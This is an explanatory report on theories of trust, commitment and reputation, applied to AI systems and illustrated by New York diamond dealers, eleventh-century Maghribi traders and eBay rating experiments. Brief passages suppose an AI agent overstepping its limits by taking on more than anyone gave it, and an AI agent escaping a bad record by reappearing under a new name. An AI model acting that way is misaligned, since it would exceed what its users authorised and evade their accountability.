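# Trust in people and trust in AI: commitments, reputations and track records

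## What trust, commitment and reputation mean

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they depend on. A parent who leaves a child with a babysitter, or a merchant who ships goods before being paid, is willing to give another person power over something they value because they expect that person not to abuse it. Philosophers ask what this attitude consists of and when it is reasonable. Sociologists and economists ask what sustains it among strangers who may never deal with each other again. The same questions now come up about artificial intelligence, because people give AI systems work that they used to give only to other people, such as answering customers or driving taxis. Some writers accept that a person could trust an artificial agent, while others hold that a person can only rely on an AI system, much as one relies on a lift or a clock.

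Relying on a person or thing means acting on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. People rely on chairs, bus timetables and the weather, as well as on one another. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something more, but they disagree about what else it requires.

### Relying on someone and trusting them

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), complained of a "strange silence" about trust among moral philosophers. She distinguished trust, which is reliance on other people's good will towards us, from other kinds of reliance, and most later accounts either build on this distinction or attack it. Suppose someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food in the local shop. People with nowhere else to buy food still shop there, but they now rely on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.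 Baier observes that this is no longer trust, because they have stopped relying on other people's good will. Similarly, a blackmailer relies on his victim's fear and a comedian on the audience's reactions, without trusting them.

Her best-known illustration is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, the neighbours would have had the wrong time and some reason to be disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. They had excellent evidence for relying on him, but he owed them nothing. The usual test for telling reliance from trust has since been whether the fitting reaction to a failure is disappointment, as with reliance, or a sense of betrayal, as with trust.

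Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". She adds that trust normally has three terms: the person who trusts, the person trusted, and the particular thing entrusted. The trusted person has some discretion, within limits, over how to look after that thing. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. People have a similar worry about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. An agent can do harm by taking on more than anyone gave it, as well as by failing at a task.

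Trust is not good in itself. Baier points out that conspiracies and exploitation also go better when people trust each other. Festenstein (2020) notes in *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness* that a client can trust a contract killer.

### Hawley's account: trust as a belief about commitments

Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at St Andrews who died in 2021, thought it was a mistake to define trust in terms of good will. She reached this view by looking at distrust, which is more than the absence of trust, though earlier writers had mostly treated it that way. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* describes a woman who does not rely on her friends to buy her champagne five days a week, but it would be odd, and rather insulting, to say that she distrusts them.

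Hawley proposes that commitment distinguishes trust from mere reliance. On this account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to keep it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate, and one can only rely or not rely on the person.

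Hawley uses office lunches to distinguish trust from reliance, in an example quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. A colleague is a bad judge of quantities and always brings too much food, and I eat what is left over. I rely on her, but I do not trust her to feed me, and if she brings less one day I have no complaint. Now suppose that we enjoy eating together, she tells me what she plans to bring tomorrow, and I say how much I look forward to it. If that amounts to a commitment on her part, my reliance has become trust, and if she brings nothing I may reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology. The example can be extended to distrust. If she has agreed to bring lunch and has forgotten three times running, I pack a sandwich because I distrust her. I also pack a sandwich on days when I sit with a man from accounts who has never offered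 me anything. I do not rely on him either, but I have no grounds to distrust him, because I do not believe he owes me lunch.

Hawley uses "commitment" broadly, for any undertaking, spoken or implied by a role, that others may hold a party to. It can be trivial or weighty, welcome or not. A doctor, for example, has unspoken commitments to a patient. A commitment is also not a state of mind. As Lewendon-Evans explains in a 2020 review of Hawley's book *How To Be Trustworthy*, someone who has accepted a party invitation and can no longer face leaving the house still has the commitment, whether or not they still intend to go.

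If being trustworthy means living up to one's commitments, then a person can fail at it through poor competence, by promising too much, as well as by shirking, so trustworthy people take care over what they take on. It also follows that people can predict what someone will do, even very well, without trusting or distrusting them. Hawley illustrates this with a story set in the Wild West, where there is an uneasy truce in town but everyone knows that anything goes in the desert. Two armed strangers meet in the desert. Each may be very confident in predicting whether the other will shoot, but neither can trust or distrust the other on the point, because neither has made a commitment about it. Shooting would show plenty of vices, but not untrustworthiness.

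### Good will and interests as rivals

Hawley's main opponents, including Baier and Karen Jones, explain trust by the motives of the trusted person. For Jones, trusting someone means being optimistic about her good will and competence, and expecting her to be moved directly by the thought that we are counting on her. On this view, I trust a friend to get me to the airport because she cares that I catch the plane, whereas I merely rely on a punctual bus driver.

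The political theorist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), also explains trust by the trusted person's motive, but the motive is incentive rather than warmth. On his account, I trust you when I think you have an interest of your own in looking after my interests, typically because you want our relationship to continue. Your interests then "encapsulate" mine. Interests that happen to coincide are not enough. If two farmers both want the same dam repaired, each can depend on the other to turn up, but neither is attending to the other's interests.

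Hardin's account fits much of ordinary commerce. A supplier who hopes for next year's order has a reason to send sound goods this year, and a buyer who understands that reason has grounds for paying in advance. The account works less well at the end of a relationship. If the supplier is about to retire and this is the last shipment, Hardin's usual reason for trust has largely gone. Yet most buyers would still think the supplier owed them sound goods, and would feel cheated as well as unlucky if the goods were bad. The commitment account explains that reaction directly. Hardin saw the difficulty, and part of his book asks why people sometimes honour commitments against their own interest.

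Accounts of trust that rest on motives explain distrust less well. Lewendon-Evans describes two cases from Hawley. Someone who lies and cheats to get what she wants deserves distrust even if she bears nobody ill will and simply never thinks about other people's interests. Conversely, an honourable campaigner may be trying to have me imprisoned for crimes I committed. She wishes me ill and I cannot count on her help, but I have no reason to distrust her, because she is open about what she is doing. In Festenstein's milder example, I can trust a tennis opponent to play by the rules while knowing that she would love to humiliate me.

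These examples are persuasive against the claim that trust always needs a belief about good will. They do not show that good will is irrelevant among friends, where its absence is often what hurts. But strangers, companies and customers can apply the commitment account without guessing at each other's motives. They need to know what a party has committed to do and whether it is likely to do it.

### An objection, and a repair

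Hawley's definitions wrongly count some people as distrustful. Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in Cases of Trust and Distrust*, describes Hillary, who is shopping for a Christmas present. An online retailer promises delivery before Christmas. She has used it before, knows the people who work there, and has no doubt that they will keep the promise. But she buys the present from a local shop because it is cheaper there and she likes to support local business. She clearly doesn't distrust the retailer, yet by Hawley's definition she does, because she believes that it has a commitment and does not rely on it to meet that commitment. Similarly, Ethel needs someone to water her plants while she is away. She doesn't distrust the reliable friend whose offer she turns down; another friend has been having a bad time, and she thinks the task would do him good.

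Tallant revises the definitions of both trust and distrust. Distrust requires that one doesn't rely on the other party *because* one doubts it will meet its commitment. Trust requires believing that the party has the commitment, and either relying on the party or, if no occasion to do so arises, believing that one could if it did.

The repair weakens the link between trust and action, and Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, removes it. For Kelsall, trust is the belief that if I were to rely on this person to keep a commitment, she would keep it. That belief may justify relying on her. Ordinary speech gives this view some support. "I trust you, so you can look after the cat" makes sense as a reason, while "I rely on you, so you can look after the cat" sounds like a mistake. The standard objection is that trust cannot be a belief if therapeutic trust is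 real trust. An example of therapeutic trust is a parent who gives a teenager an important job without much belief that he will do it properly, hoping that the gesture will make him more responsible.

The belief version is more useful here because it also fits people who have little choice. A passenger with only one bus home may wait at the stop for a driver who promised to pick her up and has twice driven past. She acts as though he will come, but it would be strange to say that she trusts him. From here on, trust means believing that a party has a commitment and will meet it, and distrust means believing that the party has a commitment and will not meet it. Baier, in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, described trust as easily wounded and slow to heal. Experimenters can use laboratory games to test this claim about how people pass from trust to distrust.

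### Uncertainty, strangers and institutions

Philosophers mostly consider trust between two people who know each other, while sociologists start from the fact that nobody could check everything daily life depends on. In *Trust and Power*, whose part on trust first appeared in 1968, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argues that a person with no trust at all could not even get up in the morning, because taking every possibility seriously would paralyze them. The future always holds more possibilities than anyone can prepare for, and trust lets people act by setting most of them aside. This claim is about what trust is for rather than what it consists of, so it is compatible with any of the accounts above. It also explains why trust saves so much effort and why losing it is so damaging.

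Luhmann's later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) separates trust from confidence. Someone out for a Sunday walk is confident that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit her. She does not weigh alternatives, because there are hardly any. Someone buying a used car could walk away, and will regret the decision if the car turns out to be a dud. Luhmann keeps the word "trust" for this second situation, in which a person chooses to take a risk and the possible damage is greater than the advantage. One can turn into the other. Confidence gives way to trust, for example, when people become able to avoid a relationship they used to take for granted. The line between them may be less clear in practice. *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, Frederiksen's interview study built on Luhmann's ideas, found that trusting and weighing risks looked more like two different ways of handling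 uncertainty than like parts of one decision.

Luhmann's distinction raises the practical question of whether the people exposed to a new technology chose to be. A customer who hires an automated service has taken a risk and may regret that decision, while a passer-by affected by the service never made one.

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier draws a different distinction, between interpersonal trust and social trust. Interpersonal trust concerns a friend's character and intentions, and rests on morals and reputation. Social trust is trust that strangers and systems will be reliable and predictable, and it rests on laws and on security technologies that constrain how people behave. A friend or the post office can take a parcel across town, but nobody could run a worldwide delivery network on friendship. Similarly, airline passengers know nothing about the pilot,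 but they trust the airline to put trained and rested pilots in its cockpits.

Schneier's scheme is useful, with two cautions. First, his social trust is partly reliance in this report's terms. It becomes trust only so far as the institution has commitments, as a post office surely does when it sells a stamp. Whether organisations can be proper objects of trust is contested. Tallant's retailer is a company with a promise on its website, and Jones counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. Hawley was more doubtful, mainly because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not carry over to groups, according to Bennett (2023) in *Trusting groups*. Second, Schneier places reputation under relations between persons, but his own example of the ride-hailing company Uber does not fit fully into that category. Driver and passenger are strangers, and they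 are kept honest partly by a star rating, which is a reputation that a company's software collects and displays.

### Track record, reputation and accountability

People often say that a firm or a machine has "earned trust", and the phrase covers at least three different things.

A track record is the recorded outcomes of what a person or system has done so far, and it can be kept in a file. Kant's neighbours had a very good track record of his habits to rely on, though Kant presumably never thought about it.

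A reputation is what a community believes about a party from its past conduct, when that belief affects how others treat the party. A surgeon's results become a reputation when patients start to choose or avoid her because of them. A reputation can also be better or worse than the facts justify, since rumour and advertising shape it too. It gives its owner a reason to behave well only if the owner has something to lose, such as customers or standing. When others penalise misconduct, for instance by refusing to trade, the penalty is called a sanction.

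Accountability is having to explain one's conduct to others and bear consequences for it. It does not depend on a track record or a reputation. A bus driver on her first morning has neither in the job, but if she runs someone over she must answer for it. Accountability is tied to commitment. Lewendon-Evans writes that misplaced trust can lead to demands for accountability, whereas misplaced reliance at most causes annoyance.

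A good record may build a reputation, and the fear of losing that reputation may keep the record good. But keeping a record involves watching people, which can conflict with trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home, then secretly follows the friend's car the whole way. By the end, it is hard to say that this person still trusts the friend. Taking out extra insurance before lending a teenager the car seems harmless by comparison. Trust is therefore compatible with some precautions but not with constant inspection, and nobody has said exactly where the boundary is.

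A party with an excellent reputation may not deserve it. Andrew Critch's undated essay *Deserving Trust, II* begins with his father, who kept every promise he made to him, and asks how to be like that. Critch answers that deserving trust means doing what the people who trusted you would have wanted when they decided to trust you, even if they can no longer observe or punish you. His test is to ask whether they would still have trusted you if they had imagined the present situation beforehand. He complains that colleagues tend to miss the point when he raises this, agreeing instead that the group should not be "perceived as" doing something bad. Concern for reputation influences conduct that others will hear about, but deserving trust in Critch's sense also depends on what someone does when nobody will find out, so a record of observed behaviour is at best indirect evidence of it.

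### The question about AI

The theories imply different conditions for trusting an AI system. On Baier's account, it would need something like good will towards the people who depend on it. On Hardin's, it would need its own interest in keeping a relationship going. On Hawley's, it would need commitments that others could hold it to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Paul Faulkner's distinction between affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other party *ought* to prove dependable, and predictive trust, which is only reliance together with the belief that things will turn out as expected. People can trust a well-tested machine in the predictive sense, so part of the disagreement over whether AI can be trusted is about what "trust" means.

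Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her examples of artificial agents were firms and government bodies, so the remark leaves open whether software could qualify. Schneier insists that today's AI systems do not. He argues that they are services that talk like friends, and that the companies behind them profit from the confusion. For the near future, he says, a human must always answer for what the system does. The dispute over whether an AI system can have commitments of its own matters in practice when a chatbot has told a customer something and somebody has to honour it.

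The question has two parts. The first is whether anyone, either the AI system itself or the people and organisations behind it, has a commitment that a person depending on the system can hold them to, and who bears the consequences if they fail to meet it. The second is how far a good track record alone can justify relying on the system when no such commitment exists, including for tasks the record does not cover and at times when nobody is watching.

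## New York's diamond dealers: trust enforced by a community

Diamond dealers in New York have long handed stones to one another on a spoken promise to pay later. For decades they mostly kept these commitments, and they have hardly ever gone to court over a broken one. Two legal scholars have studied why. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, described the trade's private rules and tribunal. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, asked why dealers obeyed the tribunal, and credited mostly their families and religious communities.

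### Stones on credit

The diamond trade needed credit. When Bernstein wrote, the De Beers cartel controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds. Ten times a year it offered boxes of them in London to selected dealers at a fixed price, with full payment due within seven days. A dealer then needed three or four months to sort, cut, polish and sell the stones, and 30 to 40 per cent of American retail sales fell in November and December. Most dealers ran small family businesses with little spare cash, so a seller often delivered the stones at once and waited thirty or sixty days for the money, roughly as long as cutting takes. Brokers and cutters also carried other people's diamonds, often without leaving a deposit or even a receipt.

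Anyone holding a packet of diamonds could profit greatly by disappearing with it. In *Stateless Commerce*, a review of a later book by Richman, Benham values the goods at $30 million a pound. They fit in a pocket, they sell anywhere in the world, and hardly anyone can trace them. A court can order a thief to pay, but it can do little once the thief has left the country and sold the stones. A dealer told Richman in 2001 that "there's no real way to get it from" a debtor who does not want to pay.

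Bernstein put more weight on the harm to the creditor when the debtor doesn't flee. A judgment from a New York court could take three years, by which time a seller short of capital might have defaulted on his own debts. The court would award the debt with interest, but usually nothing for the deals the seller had missed while waiting, because courts regard such lost profit as speculative. A quick private tribunal would fix the delay, but something else has to keep debtors from fleeing. Richman points out that a tribunal can do no more than a court about a debtor who has fled, since its worst penalty is to bar him from a trade he has already left.

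### From the introduction to the wall

The New York trade centres on the Diamond Dealers Club, a trading hall, or bourse, that had about 2,000 members when Bernstein described it. An applicant needed two years in the trade, and the club hung his photograph in the hall for ten days so that members could object. It could still drop him during a further two years of probation. A visiting dealer needed an introduction from a member, who took "full financial responsibility" for whatever the visitor did on the premises and collected 1 per cent of every deal he made. A seller who knew nothing about the visitor could therefore rely on a member he did know, who would have to pay if the visitor did not.

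A deal became binding when the parties agreed to it with the words *mazel u'broche*, a wish for luck and blessing, and usually a handshake. The club's rules held members to spoken agreements even if they had signed nothing.

Dealers did use written records for conduct that others could not easily observe, since fear for one's reputation did little to restrain it. A buyer making an offer signed across the seal of an envelope that held the stone and had the terms written on it. The offer normally bound him until one o'clock the next day. If the seller could not reach him, the seller could write an acceptance on the envelope and have a club director certify the time. This prevented a buyer who regretted his offer from escaping it by not answering the telephone. The envelope also prevented brokers from misreporting offers. Without it, a broker who received an offer of $500 a carat could report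 $400 to the seller and keep the difference, and the buyer and seller would probably never compare prices.

Every member agreed in advance to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators, who were dealers elected by the membership. Members brought about 150 complaints a year. Most ended at the compulsory conciliation stage, and thirty or forty went to judgment. The arbitrators ruled within ten days of the hearing and gave no written reasons. They could also award more than the complainant had lost. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it himself. Even a false accusation can ruin someone in a trade that relies on gossip, and the arbitrators made the accuser apologise publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

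If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he had not paid within ten working days, it posted his photograph and the ruling on the wall and sent the news to every bourse in the world federation, which then had twenty. Richman compares the result to a "Wanted" poster. This gave the loser a good reason to pay at once. It also meant that other traders mainly learned who had defied a ruling, which Bernstein suggests may be more useful to them than knowing who had been in a dispute. A defaulter could not easily return under a new name, as an eBay seller or an AI agent sometimes can, because dealers knew his face and usually his family.

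The wall works only if other dealers refuse to trade with the man on it, even though he never cheated them and may offer a generous price. Richman gives two reasons for them to refuse. Someone whom most of the trade already shuns has less future business to protect, so he is a worse risk. Dealers also judge each other partly by whom they trade with, so a firm that buys from a known cheat damages its own reputation. Exclusion need not be permanent, because a respected older merchant sometimes does a deal with a failed dealer to help him return to the trade, as much out of compassion as for profit.

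The tribunal seems to have mattered less than dealers' reputations. Dealers told Bernstein that they chose whom to deal with purely on reputation, and that they gave non-members the same terms as members, although non-members had not agreed in advance to arbitrate. If trust had depended mainly on the tribunal, non-members would have had to pay more or pay in cash. This evidence is the dealers' own account, not a comparison of prices, but it fits Bernstein's observation that non-members also seldom sued each other.

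### When honesty pays

A short calculation shows how much temptation a reputation can withstand. Suppose a dealer makes a profit of *v* in each period from honest trade, and *d* is the chance, at the end of each period, that his dealing continues into the next. He can expect *v·d* from the next period, *v·d²* from the one after that, and so on. The series adds up to *v·d*/(1 − *d*). If he cheats, he gains a sum *G* today and loses all of that future profit. Honesty therefore pays as long as

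*G* ≤ *v·d*/(1 − *d*)

Suppose a dealer clears $10,000 a month and has a 98 per cent chance each month of still being in business the next. On average he has 49 more months of trade, worth $490,000, so he would lose by running off with any packet of diamonds worth less than that.

This assumes that the whole trade shuns him. If only the victim retaliates, and the victim accounts for 5 per cent of the dealer's business, cheating costs him only 5 per cent as much, or $24,500, which is less than many single packets are worth. Punishment by the whole trade is twenty times as strong, which is why it was worthwhile for the club to send photographs of debtors around the world.

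| Situation | Monthly profit at stake | Chance of continuing | Largest gain honesty can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole trade shuns the cheat | $10,000 | 0.98 | $490,000 |
| Only a victim with 5% of his trade does | $500 | 0.98 | $24,500 |
| The whole trade shuns him, but he could earn $6,000 a month elsewhere | $4,000 | 0.98 | $196,000 |
| The whole trade shuns him, but his business is less likely to last | $10,000 | 0.90 | $90,000 |
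| The whole trade shuns him, but this is his last month | $10,000 | 0 | $0 |

Bernstein calls the sum at risk a "reputation bond", comparing it to a deposit that a person forfeits for misconduct. According to Richman, the full amount is at risk only if accurate information about past conduct reaches everyone and the traders act on it together. If only half of all cheating were discovered, the limit in the first row would fall to $245,000. Dealers usually sold the largest stones, which offered the greatest temptation to cheat, at public auction instead of privately. They did this partly to get a reliable price and partly, according to Bernstein, to reduce the risk that a buyer would break his word.

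### The last transaction

Under the same condition, any gain is worth cheating for in a dealer's last month before retirement, because he has no future trade to lose. The problem then extends to earlier months. If he retires at the end of December and everyone expects him to cheat that month, nobody will trade with him then however he behaves in November, so he has nothing to lose in November either. Hardin's account of trust had the same problem with a supplier making his last shipment.

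Richman's solution is the family firm. An older relative sponsors a young dealer's entry into the trade and promises to cover any losses he causes. The young dealer later inherits the business and the family's good name. A father who cheats in his final month therefore damages his children's living. He can also leave the same good name to several heirs at once. Suppose he has three young relatives in the trade, each with prospects like his own in mid-career, and cares half as much about their income as about his own. The family's reputation is then worth three times half of $490,000 to him, or $735,000, so he has more reason to be honest just before retiring than he had in mid-career. The problem returns if the family knows that nobody will take over the firm and it will close.

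Brokers and cutters need a different explanation. Many of them are ultra-Orthodox Jews, and Richman calls them "diamond-studded paupers" because they handle fortunes but own very little. A broker's commission can be as low as 1 or 2 per cent. By the arithmetic above, the future earnings of a broker who made $3,000 a month would be worth $147,000, and he might be carrying several times that in stones. He is also not building a firm for his sons, because he would rather they devote their lives to religious study, as he hopes to do himself.

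Someone who steals risks losing his place in the community. A rabbinical court can excommunicate a person who defies a ruling, though this is very rare. More often the community withholds smaller things, such as an honour in the synagogue service, a place in a sought-after school or a good match for a son or daughter. He could not buy these elsewhere with the proceeds of the theft. Richman's model assumes that no amount of money could compensate for losing all of them. That is not true of everyone, and Richman grants that members occasionally leave and that brokers have occasionally fled. But most men enter the trade only after years of religious study, when they already have a wife and children in the community, which makes fleeing much harder.

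Similar arrangements developed in India among people with no connection to Judaism. When Richman wrote, the Palanpuri Jains, a religious minority from northern Gujarat, ran India's seven largest diamond companies, and their family businesses had branches in the world's other cutting and trading centres. Couriers from another close community, the *angadias*, carried the stones between Mumbai and the cutting workshops of Gujarat, travelling third class by train. This supports Richman's view that any sufficiently close community can enforce such promises. The evidence would be stronger if he also had cases of close communities that entered the trade and failed.

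### An eleventh-century comparison

The economic historian Avner Greif has argued that merchants relied on community-wide punishment nine hundred years earlier. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, and a merchant in Egypt could not see what his agent in Sicily had really sold them for. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) argues that agents were honest because one who cheated a single Maghribi merchant could expect to lose the others' business too. Greif contrasts them with the Genoese traders of the twelfth century, who relied more on the courts and on the victim's own refusal to deal with the cheat again.

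The evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Fustat, the old part of Cairo. It contains 818 known documents by or about these traders. Most are letters, and only 26 are court documents. In Greif's best-known case, others accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him when they heard. Abūn complained to Hayyim, a trader he had worked with before, that Hayyim was now ashamed to receive his letters. Abūn wrote elsewhere that nobody in those lands would go into business with him.

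Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disagree, arguing that the Maghribis combined reputation with legal enforcement, much as European merchants did. As they read Abūn's case, the accusation came up in a court, the "elder" need not have been a trader, and any harm to Abūn's name supplemented formal institutions rather than replacing them. They also say that the traders known to have reprimanded him were 315 miles away, closer than Sicily. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any gathering place, including a courtyard or a synagogue. He adds that the letter gives the title "elder" to two known traders, and that the historian Moshe Gil traced the missing money to the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily.

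Greif has the stronger case on these details, but it is harder to settle how important the courts were. He finds that all the secondary literature his critics cite contains only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are too skewed a sample to measure how important the law was. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif quotes their successive drafts to show that they changed their position. In 2008 they called the legal system the main means of enforcing contracts, but by 2012 they thought the evidence allowed no sensible conclusion about its relative importance. This change weakens their original claim but doesn't prove Greif's.

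Court papers are the largest group of historical documents in the Geniza, though most concern marriages, divorces and inheritances. The scarcity of disputes with agents is therefore some evidence for Greif, but lawsuits would also be rare if the threat of one worked well. The New York evidence is clearer because the courts there could not catch a dealer who fled. Greif accepts that Maghribi courts helped to define misconduct and make it public, much as the arbitrators did on 47th Street.

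According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success keeping his associates or gaining new ones. When a whole community punishes someone because of a rumour, it may not be able to undo the punishment after the rumour turns out to be false.

### How the dealers' trust declined

An elderly Israeli dealer told Bernstein in 1989 that when he entered the business, no decent person would have considered working any other way than on trust and truth. He said people now did so because it was "good for business". Baier would hardly call the second attitude trust, but it still qualifies on the commitment account, where motive doesn't matter. However, dealers who keep their promises only because it is profitable can be relied on only while it remains profitable.

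By the time of that interview, the business was already changing. Laboratories had begun issuing certificates that graded polished stones, and the dealer Martin Rapaport had begun publishing a weekly price list. The certificates and price list let people with little expertise enter the market, and profit margins fell. Younger dealers, who knew their trading partners less well, wrote down terms that older dealers had agreed on with a handshake. After Rapaport sued the club for expelling him, it began waiting for a court to confirm the arbitrators' ruling before expelling a member, and lawyers began attending hearings regularly.

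Richman wrote in *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, a chapter from about 2008, that nine out of ten diamonds sold each year passed through Indian cutting workshops and that Indian dealers had become established in Antwerp and New York. Each community could discipline its own members, and had some reason to do so even when the victim was an outsider, because its good name brought in business. But a Jewish dealer in New York could not make a Jain dealer lose his standing in his own community. Richman warned that growth would also weaken the familiarity on which the system depended. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) likewise associates enforcement by exclusion with small groups whose members can observe one another accurately.

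Meanwhile De Beers had begun to sell branded jewellery directly to the public, bypassing the middlemen, and by some measures internet sellers had 15 per cent of American sales. Banks were also withdrawing from the family trading houses. *Diamond Dealers Cling to the Old Days* (Biesheuvel and Wild, 2017) describes how representatives of the Dutch bank ABN Amro walked into Ashit Mehta's Antwerp offices in December 2012, locked $150 million of his diamonds in a vault and left with the key. Mehta found another lender, but a dealer who loses his credit may be unable to pay his debts, however much he values his reputation, and his creditors may then be unable to pay theirs.

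Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reported that trust among the merchants had eroded and that they had also lost confidence in the arbitration. The earlier changes suggest that the mechanism weakened because dealers had less future business to lose. The tribunal could still hear a case and post a defaulter's photograph, but its rulings had never had much force apart from that loss. If a dealer's profit falls from $10,000 to $6,000 a month, and his chance of lasting another month from 98 to 95 per cent, his future in the trade is worth $114,000, less than a quarter of what it was, while the stones are as tempting as before. A son who doubts that the firm will survive also has less to inherit, which brings back the problem of the last transaction. The decline can also reinforce itself, because dealers who expect more defaults give less credit, which reduces everyone's profits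 further.

This interpretation is an inference from the order of events, and nobody has measured how much each change contributed. Looser religious and social ties may also have mattered. Bernstein had already noticed that the purely personal consequences of breaking one's word, such as guilt and the loss of friends, were becoming less important in the trade.

### What the community cost outsiders

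A newcomer without relatives in the business started at a disadvantage, even if he was honest. Established dealers got stones on credit, while he had to pay cash until people knew him. Offering to sign an enforceable contract did not help much, because suing over a breach would still have been slow and expensive for the other side. The same barrier existed on the Indian side of the trade, where one exporter said he had stayed small because he had no brother to send to Antwerp. Business Standard's *Can 'one village one family' model of Indian diamond industry survive?* describes a circle of families, linked largely by marriage, that kept control for generations and has only recently begun to open.

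The power to exclude someone from a trade can also be used for reasons unrelated to unpaid debts. After the Second World War the New York club refused to deal with Germans, and an antitrust suit in 1951 challenged the practice. In the early 1980s the club expelled Rapaport, officially for insulting the industry in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was his price list, which gave buyers information that dealers had kept to themselves. The club also asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped publishing. The exclusion failed because he paid his debts and people wanted his list. The club readmitted him, and he later sat on its board of arbitrators.

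Under American competition law, agreements among rivals not to deal with someone are suspect. In *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms*, Richman examines three lawsuits over such refusals by diamond dealers, from 1952, 1983 and 2006. According to *An Essay on Diamonds, Trust, and Antitrust*, he argues that judges should weigh the benefits of certain boycotts against their harms, because the failure of the courts made those boycotts necessary. This is a reasonable defence of shunning someone who will not pay, but it would not have covered the campaign against Rapaport.

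Secrecy also protected the dealers at other people's expense. A column on IDEX Online, a trade website, alleged that people at the New York club learned through an arbitration about a fraud involving diamond grading certificates, long before most of the industry knew. The dispute was supposedly between two partners in the fraud, one of whom had not returned the other's stones. In a later column, Even-Zohar (2008) reported that quite a few readers had also known about the arbitration, and asked why none of them had spoken up. The club sent a formal response. If the allegation is true, the tribunal was helping the two partners settle their dispute while their customers knew nothing about the fraud.

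People far from the trading halls suffered much more. For decades, Richman recounts, dealers' networks bought stones from warlords in countries such as Angola and Sierra Leone and mixed them with other stones in Antwerp. This was very hard to stop because the stones passed through many layers of independent middlemen and nobody could trace them. The industry agreed to certify the origin of rough diamonds only in 2002, after campaigners had threatened demand for engagement rings.

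## eBay: trust between strangers from recorded ratings

A buyer on the auction site eBay may know only a seller's screen name and ratings from earlier customers, whereas a New York diamond dealer knew the man he gave credit to by sight and usually knew his family too. The eBay buyer also normally pays before receiving the goods. In 2007, about 84 million people traded $60 billion worth of goods on eBay.

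Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, note that members of close communities learn by word of mouth whom to deal with. eBay replaces word of mouth with written ratings that anyone can read. A seller who cheats on eBay has much less to lose than a dealer in a close community did, because he risks only his sales under one name, not his friends or his place in the synagogue.

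### What a rating asks of the buyer

In eBay's original system, the buyer and seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale and add a one-line comment. A member's score was the number of different people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one, and eBay showed it on each of the member's listings. Newcomers started at zero and had a sunglasses icon beside their names for the first thirty days.

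The system depends on buyers leaving ratings, but a buyer can judge the seller only after the deal is over, when a rating helps only strangers. Purely selfish buyers would leave no ratings at all. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports that about half of buyers left one, and compares a positive rating to saying thank you. Sellers received a negative rating only 1 per cent of the time.

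### One dealer under eight names

Buyers should be willing to pay more to a seller with a good record because they run less risk. At least fifteen earlier studies had looked for this premium, and most found some effect of ratings on prices or sales. But highly rated sellers may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or stock better goods, and buyers may be paying for those things.

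Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, dealt in vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts with no ratings and put together 200 pairs of lots he judged equal in subject and value. He chose at random which lot of each pair to sell under his established name, and sold the other under a new one. He listed the two lots in different weeks, with the same information in a slightly different layout, and gave every buyer the same service.

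The researchers compared 198 pairs after discarding two because of a listing error. The lot under the established name did better in 81 pairs and worse in 58. The rest were ties, mostly because neither lot sold. Under the established name, 63 per cent of lots sold, compared with 56 per cent under the new ones. The researchers estimated that buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more for lots under the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a discount of about 1 per cent to a premium of about 19 per cent.

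Swanson ran every account, so the buyers who paid more did not get a more honest seller. They were paying for the established name's record, though some of the premium may have come from customers who remembered him. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding on the established name's lots, counting each bidder once per lot, but only 11 per cent on the new names' lots.

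The researchers then used fictitious buyers to buy lots from three of the new accounts and leave each account one or two negative ratings saying that the goods were not as described. Swanson listed another 35 pairs, this time comparing new sellers with and without negative ratings. The accounts without negative ratings sold 16 lots and those with them sold 14, and there was no measurable difference in what buyers would pay.

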